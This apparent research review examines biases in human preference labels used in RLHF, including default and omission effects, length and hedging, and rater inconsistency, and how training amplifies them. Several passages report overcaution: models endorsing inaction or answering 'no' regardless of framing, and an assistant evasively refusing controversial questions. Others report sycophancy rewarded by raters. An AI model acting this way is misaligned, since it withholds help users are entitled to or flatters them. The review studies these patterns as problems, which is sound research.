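*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, people read excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and marked which themes from a list applied. One group worked unaided. Other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, as a list that named AI as the source, or already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

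Annotators readily took up the suggestions. The mix of labels changed significantly, and their majority decisions overlapped more with the model's own labels. Annotators felt more confident with the suggestions but weren't faster. They spent an average of 54 seconds on an excerpt when they worked alone, 66 with the highlights and 78 with the plain list, though some of the extra time probably went on a question about how useful the suggestions were. The language models scored higher when the researchers graded them using the assisted labels. If a developer pre-selected the current reward model's choice in each comparison, raters could similarly appear to confirm that the reward model was right.

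Moving towards a suggestion is not always a mistake. The software may point out a theme that the reader missed, and these excerpts had no agreed right answers. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) used a task with right answers. The researchers showed 2,784 people tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure "according to the AI", and asked whether the figure was correct. They had planted errors in some figures. Annotators caught 82% of the errors with altered digits and 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the reporting rules. People accepted a wrong default most often where they were least able to check it. However, no group worked without suggestions, so some of those misses would probably have happened anyway.

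Half the annotators had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without it). A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that better pay would reduce the bias, although the bonus was only 75 pence. Attitudes mattered more, and annotators who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors.

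Raters will probably vote for the current version more often if they are asked to explain their choice only when they vote against it, because voting against it then takes more effort.

Quality control can also create a default when a second judge is shown a preference label and asked whether it is supported. *JABER* (2026) describes how an annotator can pick a reply because it is longer, two later judges who also like length can approve the choice, and the developer can then count three opinions in its favour. Hiding the first label from the later judges would stop it from acting as a default, but they would still share the annotator's liking for length.

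### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, the model many people had been using, from ChatGPT's menu. Users protested, some saying they had lost a companion, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again. On the surface this looks like status-quo bias on a very large scale. Like Coca-Cola's customers before them, users demanded the old product back when the company offered one it considered better.

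Unlike the tasters in Coca-Cola's blind tests, the users who protested over GPT-4o knew which model they were using, and the two models really did differ. Users complained that GPT-5 was colder and more curt, and OpenAI soon said it would make the model warmer. Somebody who had never used either model might also have preferred GPT-4o's replies. If so, the preference belongs in r, not in θ. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also said that GPT-5 had seemed less capable at launch than it was because of a fault in the system that chose which version would answer.

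Switching was also disruptive, because people had worked out prompts that suited GPT-4o and some were partway through long pieces of writing with it. A user could accept that GPT-5 gave better answers and still reasonably object to losing GPT-4o in the middle of a project. OpenAI also took the choice away without warning, which people may resent even if they would have switched by themselves. The users who complained were not a random sample, since those who liked GPT-5 or hadn't noticed a change had little reason to post about it.

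To detect this bias, researchers would need to show raters both models' replies to the same prompts, first without names and then with the names correct for some raters and swapped for others. If GPT-4o's replies did better under their own name than under GPT-5's, the name influenced raters' choices. If long-standing users chose GPT-4o's unnamed replies more often than newcomers did, they might have grown used to its style, or the people who stayed might be those who already liked it.

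The protest did not produce preference labels, but ChatGPT also asks its users to compare replies. Regular users of GPT-4o may well recognise its style, so hiding the model's name would not make the comparison fully blind.

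## Do raters favour refusal and inaction by an AI system?

Declining a request or asking before acting usually leaves things as they are. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of tax documents. One version of the agent deletes 40 files that look like duplicates, and another lists them and asks whether to delete them. A rater who prefers the second may reasonably think that a wrong deletion would do more harm than a minute's delay. The rater shows omission bias only if they would be more lenient about equal harm caused by leaving the folder alone, for instance if the user then sent the tax office an outdated copy.

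Ritov and Baron found a bias towards inaction in people's own choices, but a rater is judging inaction by the AI. No published experiment seems to have measured omission bias in preference labels for AI agents. There is more evidence on what models recommend after training that includes such labels.

### Models that advise people to do nothing

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked language models to decide, or to advise people, in realistic dilemmas. The first of their four studies compared the models with a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. Thirteen of the 22 dilemmas set costs and benefits against a moral rule, for example in deciding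 whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, for example in deciding whether to save water in a drought.

In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would break a moral rule. Respect for rules therefore cannot fully explain the difference.

The clearest figures come from questions about helping others. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a hated job that helps many people. Half the difference in log-odds between the two cases, the measure used earlier for the investment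 questions, is about 2.4 for the models and about zero for people. The models' figure is rough because it averages over models and dilemmas, but it is around ten times the 0.25 from Ritov and Baron's keypress choices. Staying in a job is both inaction and the status quo, so this comparison doesn't show which of the two the models favoured.

The second study, with 474 people, found the same omission bias and also a tendency in most of the models to answer "no". The third, with 491 people, found both again in everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on it. People's answers shifted by an average of 4.6 percentage points between such wordings,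 while the shift for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Not all models lean towards inaction, even within that generation. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 requests each to GPT-4o and o1-mini for advice on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o answered yes to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time and o1-mini 99.2% of the time. In the version where somebody must push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, GPT-4o never answered yes, while o1-mini answered yes 40.1% of the time, answered no 19.4% of the time and declined to answer 33.1% of the time. A model can thus refuse often and still recommend drastic action when it does answer, so its refusal rate is a poor measure of omission bias.

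### Inaction, or the word "no"?

A model biased towards answering "no" will often appear to favour inaction, because most questions about conduct ask whether to do something. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces OMIT, a benchmark of 218 dilemmas that measures omission bias across pairs of questions. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which is suffering on the road, and a friend in the car knows how to put it down. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to have them kill the deer. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop them.

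A model that favours putting the deer down should answer yes to the first question and no to the second, while one that favours leaving it alive should answer no and then yes. If a model answers no to both, it has chosen the default each time, and OMIT counts this as omission bias. OMIT counts two yeses as action bias.

This design separates a preference for inaction from a preference about the deer, but it does not separate omission bias from a habit of saying "no", since "no" means inaction in both versions. Two more questions would do that:

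| What happens by default | Question | What "no" means |
|---|---|---|
| The friend waits | Will you have your friend kill the deer? | Inaction |
| The friend waits | Will you leave the deer as it is? | Action |
| The friend is about to kill it | Will you stop your friend? | Inaction |
| The friend is about to kill it | Will you let your friend go ahead? | Action |

A model with a pure omission bias answers the table's four questions "no", "yes", "no", "yes", in that order, while a model that simply favours "no" answers "no" to all four. OMIT includes only the first and third questions, which both models answer "no".

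With that reservation, the results are as follows.

| Model | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

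Random answers would produce inaction in both versions a quarter of the time and action in both equally often, so the gap between the first two columns is more informative than the first column alone. Seven of the eight models lean towards inaction, while Gemini 2.0 Flash leans towards action. The larger model in each family was less biased, but Lee and colleagues do not claim that larger models are less biased in general, since the models may also differ in their training.

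The rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas because the researchers selected difficult ones. They had a language model answer each dilemma from five philosophical viewpoints, and kept it only if at least two viewpoints consistently favoured opposite outcomes. On average, the eight models chose inaction in both versions about 30% of the time for the kept dilemmas and about 12% for the discarded ones. OMIT also has no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the models choose inaction more often than people do.

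Some of the apparent omission bias may come from models answering without deliberating. When the researchers told models to reason before answering, or to state a moral principle and then apply it, the models chose double inaction less often and gave more consistent answers. They also chose double action more often, so the instructions did not simply remove a bias.

Evidence on newer models suggests that a bias towards answering "no" exists but is far from universal. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun looked for a tendency to agree and instead found a lean towards "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes and no raised the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), Huang tested ten newer models on 20 moral dilemmas,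 separately varying the word for each answer, the order of the answers and what the question proposed.

Each effect is measured from zero to one, where one means that the wording decides every answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", of which 0.70 was due to the word itself and 0.21 to its position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards either word, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed, even when the answers were labelled A and B. Both of OMIT's questions propose acting, so a model like Luna could score as biased towards action merely because it tends to affirm.

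Huang also let models write their decisions in their own words and had a judge model record which course they chose. The models chose a course in 97.5% of answers, and two families of judge models agreed on 99.3% of the classifications. Combining OMIT's two defaults with free-form answers would test omission bias more cleanly, because a preference for answering "no" could not affect the results.

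### Did preference labels cause it?

In their last study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the origin of both biases by comparing versions of Llama 3.1. The chat version showed them strongly. The base model did not, and neither did Centaur, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Since Centaur was also fine-tuned, not all fine-tuning produces the biases, and they probably arise when developers tune a model to be a chatbot.

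Maier, one of the three researchers, went a little further in comments to Dolan, blaming efforts to align the model with what "the company and its users considered good behavior". He also said that people's ratings of replies are not enough to detect such biases. That claim is well supported, since a rater who sees only one version of a question cannot notice that the model would contradict itself on the other. But the comparison does not show that the ratings caused the bias. Tuning a chat model also includes training on example answers, some of which refuse dangerous requests and could teach caution by themselves.

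The model's bias towards answering "no" is particularly unlikely to come from raters passing on their own bias, because the people in these studies barely had one. Raters could instead have rewarded "no" because it was usually the right answer, if many of the sensitive questions in the training data asked whether it was all right to do something harmful. The model may then have learned to favour the word as well as the judgement. It is also possible that the base model already had the bias, but that its answers partly hid it, since base models often answer questions erratically.

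Testing a model after each stage of its training would help identify which stage causes double inaction. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested OLMo-2 and Zephyr this way for predictable writing, and the same models could be given OMIT's dilemmas. If double inaction becomes common after training on example answers, preference labels are not needed to explain it. If it appears only after DPO, further evidence would be needed that the labels favour inaction, such as from retraining without the pairs in which only one reply recommends acting. Lee and colleagues say they did not examine how omission bias emerges or changes during instruction tuning or RLHF. For now, the evidence points to some part of chat tuning in one family of models.

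### People may expect machines to act

Even if raters have an omission bias when judging people, they may not apply it to a machine. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues described a runaway train that would kill several miners unless somebody diverted it towards one. Some participants read that a repairman stood at the switch, and others that a robot did. Participants expected the robot to divert the train more than they expected the repairman to, and blamed the robot more than the repairman for doing nothing.

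Later work supports only part of this. In *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), Malle and colleagues brought together 13 studies and found that people hold humans and robots to broadly similar standards of what they should do. The difference in blame was more robust but specific to inaction. People blamed a robot more than a human for failing to sacrifice one person to save several. The researchers suggest that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible decision but not with a robot, though their evidence for this is mixed.

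The relevant comparison for labels is between a machine that acts and one that doesn't. The mine studies suggest that omission bias is weaker when people judge machines, but they don't establish that it reverses, because a robot could get more blame than a person for standing by and still get even more blame for killing somebody by acting. Flipping a switch that kills one person to save several is also very different from handling a folder of tax documents. Still, an assistant's purpose is to do what its user asks, and a rater who keeps that in mind has a reason to be impatient with one that does nothing.

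### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Whether acting is better than asking first depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, which raters have to guess. Suppose that correcting a calendar entry is worth 1 if the agent is right and −4 if it is wrong, and that asking first is worth 0. For a rater who thinks the agent errs 10% of the time, acting is worth 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. For one who thinks it errs 30% of the time, acting is worth 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first rater prefers the agent that acts 62% of the time and the second 38%, even though both value the outcomes identically and neither has an omission bias.

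In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose that raters judge each action by how well things would go if the agent, as the rater imagines it, carried on from there. The standard models they criticise assume either that raters look only at what happened or that raters imagine an agent that always takes the best possible action.

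In one experiment, people recruited online compared 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. The driving was legal in every clip, but one clip in each pair showed faster driving that left less room for error. Beforehand, one group saw a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. The people who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the car drive well (p = 0.015).

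The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that if we pick one person at random from each video group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. The group that saw neither video did not differ significantly from either of the others, so the study does not show what raters believe when nobody tells them anything. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because many failed attention checks, and used only answers in which they reported extremely high confidence. Driving slowly is not inaction, so applying the result to agents that ask or abstain is an inference.

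Dandekar and colleagues also simulated how raters' wrong beliefs about an agent's ability affect training, using an agent that crosses a grid with a goal and two cliff squares. When the agent never slipped, training on labels from simulated raters who knew this gave an average return of 7.92, while labels from raters who thought it moved at random half the time gave 3.47. When the agent did move at random half the time, labels from accurate raters gave −7.36 and labels from raters who thought it never slipped gave −8.45. Underestimating the agent therefore lowered the return more than overestimating it in these two cases, though the results for intermediate levels of error were less regular.

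Raters' beliefs about agents can also go out of date. Someone who formed their view on an older, more error-prone model may keep preferring the version that asks before acting, and labels collected at that time may make a later model too cautious even though it rarely makes the same mistakes. This preference looks like omission bias in the data, but telling raters the agent's actual error rate should weaken it, whereas a real omission bias would remain.

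### Who is judging the refusal?

Refusals provide the most direct evidence about what raters reward, and that evidence is mixed. *Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that an earlier Anthropic assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. In this case, preference labels made the model more passive. But the crowdworkers may have judged each comparison correctly, since an evasive reply to a request for help with a crime is better than a helpful one. The problem arose when the model also evaded questions that deserved an answer.

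People who write their own requests tend to dislike refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose between replies from two unnamed models. Refusals on ethical grounds won significantly less often than ordinary replies, and also less often than refusals in which the model said it was unable to do the task. This disadvantage was smaller when the request was highly sensitive or the refusal gave a detailed explanation. Paid raters may judge refusals differently, because they gain nothing from a compliant reply to somebody else's request and may worry about having approved a harmful one.

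Paid raters also disagree with one another about refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted the reasons for disagreement in MultiPref and a version of HelpSteer2 into four broad classes, one of which was refusals. Some raters prefer a reply that complies, while others prefer one that declines. When both replies decline, raters disagree about how a reply should decline. If these differences are stable, the average θ for refusal in a set of labels depends on which raters the developer hired and whether it told them to look for harm or for helpfulness.

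The sign of θ therefore probably depends on the task. I expect it to be negative for refusals of ordinary requests, particularly when the rater is the person who asked. It may be positive when raters look for harm, although much of their preference for refusal will be sound judgement about dangerous requests. I would not assume either sign for agents that can edit files or send messages. A preference for agents that ask first could come from omission bias or from a belief that the agent is unreliable, and people may also blame a machine for failing to act. A developer who wants to correct for θ should estimate it separately for refusals and for agents' decisions not to act.

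## What other biases do preference labels carry, and how stable are the labels?

Researchers have measured how preference labels vary with a reply's length, formatting and expressed doubt, but apparently not with a "current" tag. Their results show roughly how large these known biases are, and how hard it is to tell bias from good judgement even with tens of thousands of ratings.

### Length and formatting

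The newest detailed measurement comes from *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analyses PRISM, a public dataset of conversations that people around the world had with 21 language models in late 2023. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored every reply from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 replies and 1,396 participants. It compares replies to the same prompt scored by the same person, so strict raters or dull questions cannot explain the results. It also adjusts for which model wrote each reply and where the reply appeared on the screen.

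| Feature of the reply | Change in score per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases of caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

Scores were more strongly associated with length than with relevance, at least as software measures relevance. In a typical conversation, the best and worst replies scored 52 points apart, so 5.56 points is about a tenth of the gap.

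Much of this preference for longer replies may be sound judgement. The median reply was only 57 words long, so an extra sentence could easily have added something useful, and participants saw longer replies as more factual and informative. Participants also differed in taste, as those who asked for shorter answers in their comments gave length less weight in later conversations. Tastes like these belong in r rather than θ.

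Later in each conversation, participants chose between two replies from the same model, which is closer to comparing two versions of one assistant. The effect of length fell to 1.84 points in these comparisons. Together, the weights for all the features from the opening replies predicted the preferred reply in only 54.8% of pairs.

*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a similar length bias in other datasets. The bias was consistent but modest, and length alone could not separate chosen replies from rejected ones. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared several collections of human feedback and found that most traits mattered about equally in each, but votes from public chatbot arenas, unlike the other collections, did not favour polite replies. A θ estimated from one group of raters may therefore be wrong for another.

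Length bias can also hide or exaggerate status-quo bias. Suppose a new version writes longer replies, which adds 0.3 to its log-odds of being preferred, while a "current" tag adds 0.3 to the old version's. Labels on equally good replies will split evenly, and the developer will see no bias. If the new version writes shorter replies, both biases favour the old one, and the developer may attribute the whole effect to the tag, though half of it comes from length.

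### Agreement with the user

Raters also seem to favour replies that agree with the user, which would encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Chen and colleagues cite *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) for this.

Newer data from PRISM suggest that people may reward agreement more than they expect to. Before their conversations, participants rated how important it was to them that an AI should reflect their values or cultural perspectives. The average was 54 out of 100, the lowest for any of the seven attributes that Chen and colleagues compared. After each conversation, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered in their choice of reply. The average for values rose to 67, while the averages for the other six all fell.

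The rise has other possible explanations. Participants could mark an attribute as not applicable, and in unguided conversations they did so most often for values, which left out people to whom values hadn't mattered. The study also steered more than half the conversations towards the participant's values or a controversial topic.

Raters who prefer replies that agree with them will favour existing arrangements only if they already support those arrangements. If most raters come from one country and approve of its laws, their labels will seem to favour the status quo. A developer could test for this by asking raters for their own opinions. If raters who want reform also prefer replies that defend the current law, agreement cannot explain their preference.

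### Expressed uncertainty

The main evidence that raters dislike doubt is now historical. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024) searched four datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 4.47% of chosen replies and 5.02% of rejected ones. If every hedged reply had been paired with an unhedged one, the hedged replies would have won about 47% of the time, which makes θ about −0.12. If some pairs had hedges on both sides, θ would be somewhat further from zero.

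Confident phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected replies (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and plain statements did best.

Raters who dislike hedging are not necessarily mistaken, because models may hedge when they are guessing. When Zhou and colleagues gave language models multiple-choice questions, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the answers that expressed certainty. Raters who marked hedged replies down may have done so because the answers were worse. But Chen and colleagues cite another 2024 study, by Hosking and colleagues, in which people judged assertive replies to be more factual than they were, which differences in answer quality cannot explain.

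In the newer analysis of PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that cautious phrases had almost no effect on scores. They counted caveats and cautions of all kinds, so their result does not contradict the older one.

If raters dislike doubt, they may mark down an agent that asks before it acts, since asking shows it is unsure. This would work against any omission bias. This is an inference, because both studies looked at written replies rather than agents.

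### Do raters give the same answer twice?

If a rater would choose differently next week, their label is only weak evidence of quality. Few researchers have had the same people repeat the same comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did so with ten people, who first compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, the model had used stored facts about the person for only one reply. Three days later, they judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% where they had first called a reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, though with so few people the difference could be due to chance.

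The Bradley-Terry model gives these figures a rough meaning. If a rater has a chance p of choosing a given reply each time, and the two choices are independent, then

chance of the same choice twice = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. This figure slightly understates how firm the preferences were, because the study counted a switch to "about the same" as a disagreement. But paid raters judging answers to strangers' questions may well be less consistent than the ten people in this study. The ten judged answers to their own questions, and software had selected pairs that differed substantially.

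Raters may be more consistent when they describe replies than when they say which they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two replies were, then rated the same pairs again after a substantial delay and in reverse order. Their ratings were highly stable. Scores for AI images fell in between in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026). One person rescored some of the images after six months, and the two sets of scores agreed moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Most of the changes were small.

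How a researcher repeats a question can also affect how stable the answers look. *PRISM-X* (2026) went back to 530 people who had described their ideal AI for PRISM in 2023, showed them what they had written, asked whether they still agreed and let them edit it. The edits averaged 57 characters. Because keeping the old text took no effort, status-quo bias would make these preferences look more stable than they are. Hiding the first answers, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, avoids this.

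Averages over many raters can be stable even when individual raters are not. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human preferences about where advertising should appear in AI replies, using the same comparisons with and without a label. When the researchers randomly split the data in half, preferences in the two halves matched very closely, with reliabilities of 0.966 and 0.975 for the two conditions. But a bias that raters share will appear in both halves. The same with-and-without design would also work for a "current" tag.

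Individual raters have lasting tastes, but a few conversations are not enough to measure them. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much people valued length, but with a median of six conversations per person, personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points. A developer who wants to estimate each rater's θ will need far more comparisons per rater.

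### Defending a reply they had rejected

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice if their choices were changed. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from a public Anthropic dataset. After half of the choices, they saw a new page with one reply under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked for a reason. For each person, four of these ten pages showed the reply they had rejected.

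Raters said something was wrong in only 18 of the 200 switched trials (9%). One rater had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other reply, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the rater praised it as specific and accurate.

This does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because each switch came after the rater had chosen. In ordinary labelling, the developer would already have recorded the real choice. A rater could have judged the pair well and then forgotten which text was which, especially since the page did not show the two replies side by side. Others may have noticed the switch but not mentioned it, since the page only asked them to explain the choice. In 34.5% of the switched trials, the rater's reason still described the reply they had really chosen, so they remembered something about it. In 21%, the reason described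 the reply swapped in, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. Language models did most of this sorting, though Wu reports a manual check of the first round.

The 200 trials are also not independent. Thirty-nine of the 50 raters missed all four switches, so the 18 detections came from 11 people. If every trial had an independent 9% chance of detection, about 34 raters would have missed all four. Some raters were evidently more alert than others, so Wu's 95% interval of 86% to 94% is probably too narrow, because it was calculated as if the trials were independent.

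Wu's experiment suggests that many raters are not strongly attached to a choice they have just made. It also raises the possibility that being told on screen that a reply is theirs affects what raters notice in it. A "current" tag might similarly prompt them to look for the tagged reply's strengths, but the experiment does not test this, because Wu asked people to justify a choice, not to make one. Wu cites earlier research with photographs of faces, in which people's later choices followed preferences researchers had falsely attributed to them. That makes it somewhat more plausible that raters become attached to their own earlier picks.

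### From no opinion to a genuine preference

Some unstable labels may come from raters who had no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, place labels on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences, with constructed preferences in between. Non-attitudes are answers people give when asked about something on which they have no opinion. The idea comes from Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political questions varied almost at random from one survey to another. Constructed preferences are ones people assemble on the spot from whatever stands out. Genuine preferences tend to survive a delay or a change of wording and to predict what people do. The researchers treat misreading the task as a separate problem.

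They looked for these in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts, on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM they found 44 cases in which one person gave the same reply to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They judged 25 of these to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four misreadings and one a genuine but unsettled view. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

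These cases illustrate unstable ratings but can't show how common they are, because the researchers picked them for their inconsistency. Some of the changes may also have been reasonable, because PRISM participants scored several replies together, and a greeting might deserve a higher score beside bad replies than beside good ones.

The paper's overall inconsistency rate for PRISM is hard to interpret. In the main text, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) are inconsistent, but in an appendix the figure is 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) at the same similarity threshold. Only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, and people can reasonably score different replies differently.

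In PluriHarms, when two prompts asked for the same thing in different words, 71% of people's paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. But these figures come from only three pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

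### Error, or a kind of person?

If some raters have no stable opinion, a developer might want to remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues test this on PluriHarms with a measure of inconsistency for each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

inconsistency = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ variance expected if the same number of that person's ratings were drawn at random

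An inconsistency value near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across all prompts. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The researchers then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether each prompt was harmful. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the decision for 18.6% of prompts.

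It is unclear how that percentage was calculated. The appendix instead reports that 17 prompts flipped when the panels contained only the more consistent raters, and 11 when they contained only the less consistent ones. Some close decisions would also flip if the raters were split at random, so these counts should be compared with the number that flip under a random split.

Whether the filter removes errors depends on why the inconsistent raters gave lower scores. They may have been careless. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, which looks lenient if most prompts deserve a higher score. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, though passing a check doesn't guarantee care on every prompt.

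Alternatively, these raters may have been more discerning. The measure does not repeat any prompt, and prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who gives every privacy prompt about 80 counts as more consistent than one who gives 20 to a harmless privacy question and 90 to a request for help with stalking. The filter could therefore remove people who read closely and keep those who react to the topic.

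The inconsistent raters may also have been more permissive people. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so filtering them out probably does not remove one obvious social group. It could still remove lenient opinions, and if the raters hold those sincerely, discarding their labels makes the majority stricter without making it more accurate.

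Asking the same raters about the same prompts some weeks later would help decide between these explanations. Careless raters would give different answers, while discerning or permissive ones would mostly repeat theirs. Until then, the 18.6% shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the filtered labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether filtering improves reward models is still an open question.

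Filtering out inconsistent raters would not remove status-quo bias, and it could increase the share of biased raters. A rater who always picks the reply tagged "current" will pick it again when the same pair comes back with the same tag, and so will look more reliable than one who weighs the content and sometimes changes their mind.

### Weak preferences leave room for the status quo

Defaults and familiarity probably have the most influence on raters without a firm preference. This is an inference, since none of these studies tests it with AI replies, but part of it follows from the Bradley-Terry model. The retest figures of 59% and 74% correspond to choosing the favoured reply about 71% and 85% of the time. If the favoured reply also carries a tag with a θ of 0.25, the value that Ritov and Baron's keypress choices suggested, a 50% chance of being chosen rises to 56%, a 71% chance to 76%,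 and an 85% chance to 88%. The same bias changes about twice as many labels on evenly matched pairs as on clear ones.

θ itself may also be larger for close pairs, as Samuelson and Zeckhauser's results suggest.

However, a rater with no opinion does not have to follow the default. They might choose at random, which adds noise without favouring either version, or pick the longer reply because it looks more thorough. If weak preferences do lead raters to follow the default, moving a "current" tag from one reply to the other should change more labels on pairs where raters often contradict themselves than on pairs where they rarely do. If the tag changes about as many labels in both groups, weak preferences don't explain its effect.

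## What do biased labels do to training and evaluation?

If raters share a status-quo bias of θ = 0.5, the current version wins 62% of comparisons with an equally good alternative. A language model trained on those labels could produce the favoured kind of reply more than 99% of the time, and the training would appear successful on a test that used the same raters' labels.

### How a small bias grows

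A reward model's input is the prompt and the reply, without anything else that was on the rater's screen. It can therefore learn the effect of a "current" tag only through features of the text that tend to accompany the tag, such as the current assistant's habit of opening with sympathy. If nothing in the text distinguishes the current version from the other, the tag shrinks the gaps between scores without favouring either version. When raters favour a feature of the text itself, such as a refusal or a familiar phrase, the reward model can learn the whole bias.

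Let c be the amount of bias that the reward model absorbs. It would ordinarily lie between zero and θ, though it could be larger because models sometimes exaggerate patterns in their training data. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites image classifiers that exaggerated the link between gender and activity.

In the exact solution to the RLHF objective, each reply has its probability under the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. Suppose reply A has the favoured feature and reply B does not. Dividing one probability by the other removes the rescaling and leaves

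odds of A over B after training = odds under the reference model × e^((r(A) − r(B) + c)/β)

If the replies are equally good, the bias multiplies the odds of the favoured reply by e^(c/β), a factor that Ferrara and colleagues also derive. With c at 0.5 and β at 0.1, this is e^5, or about 148. A model that started with even odds would produce the favoured reply about 148 times as often as the other.

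| Absorbed bias c | Share of favoured replies at β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 55% | 73% |
| 0.25 | 56% | 62% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The β = 1 column also shows how often raters whose θ equals c would choose the favoured reply. Training exaggerates their bias when β is below 1, because it divides every difference in reward by β.

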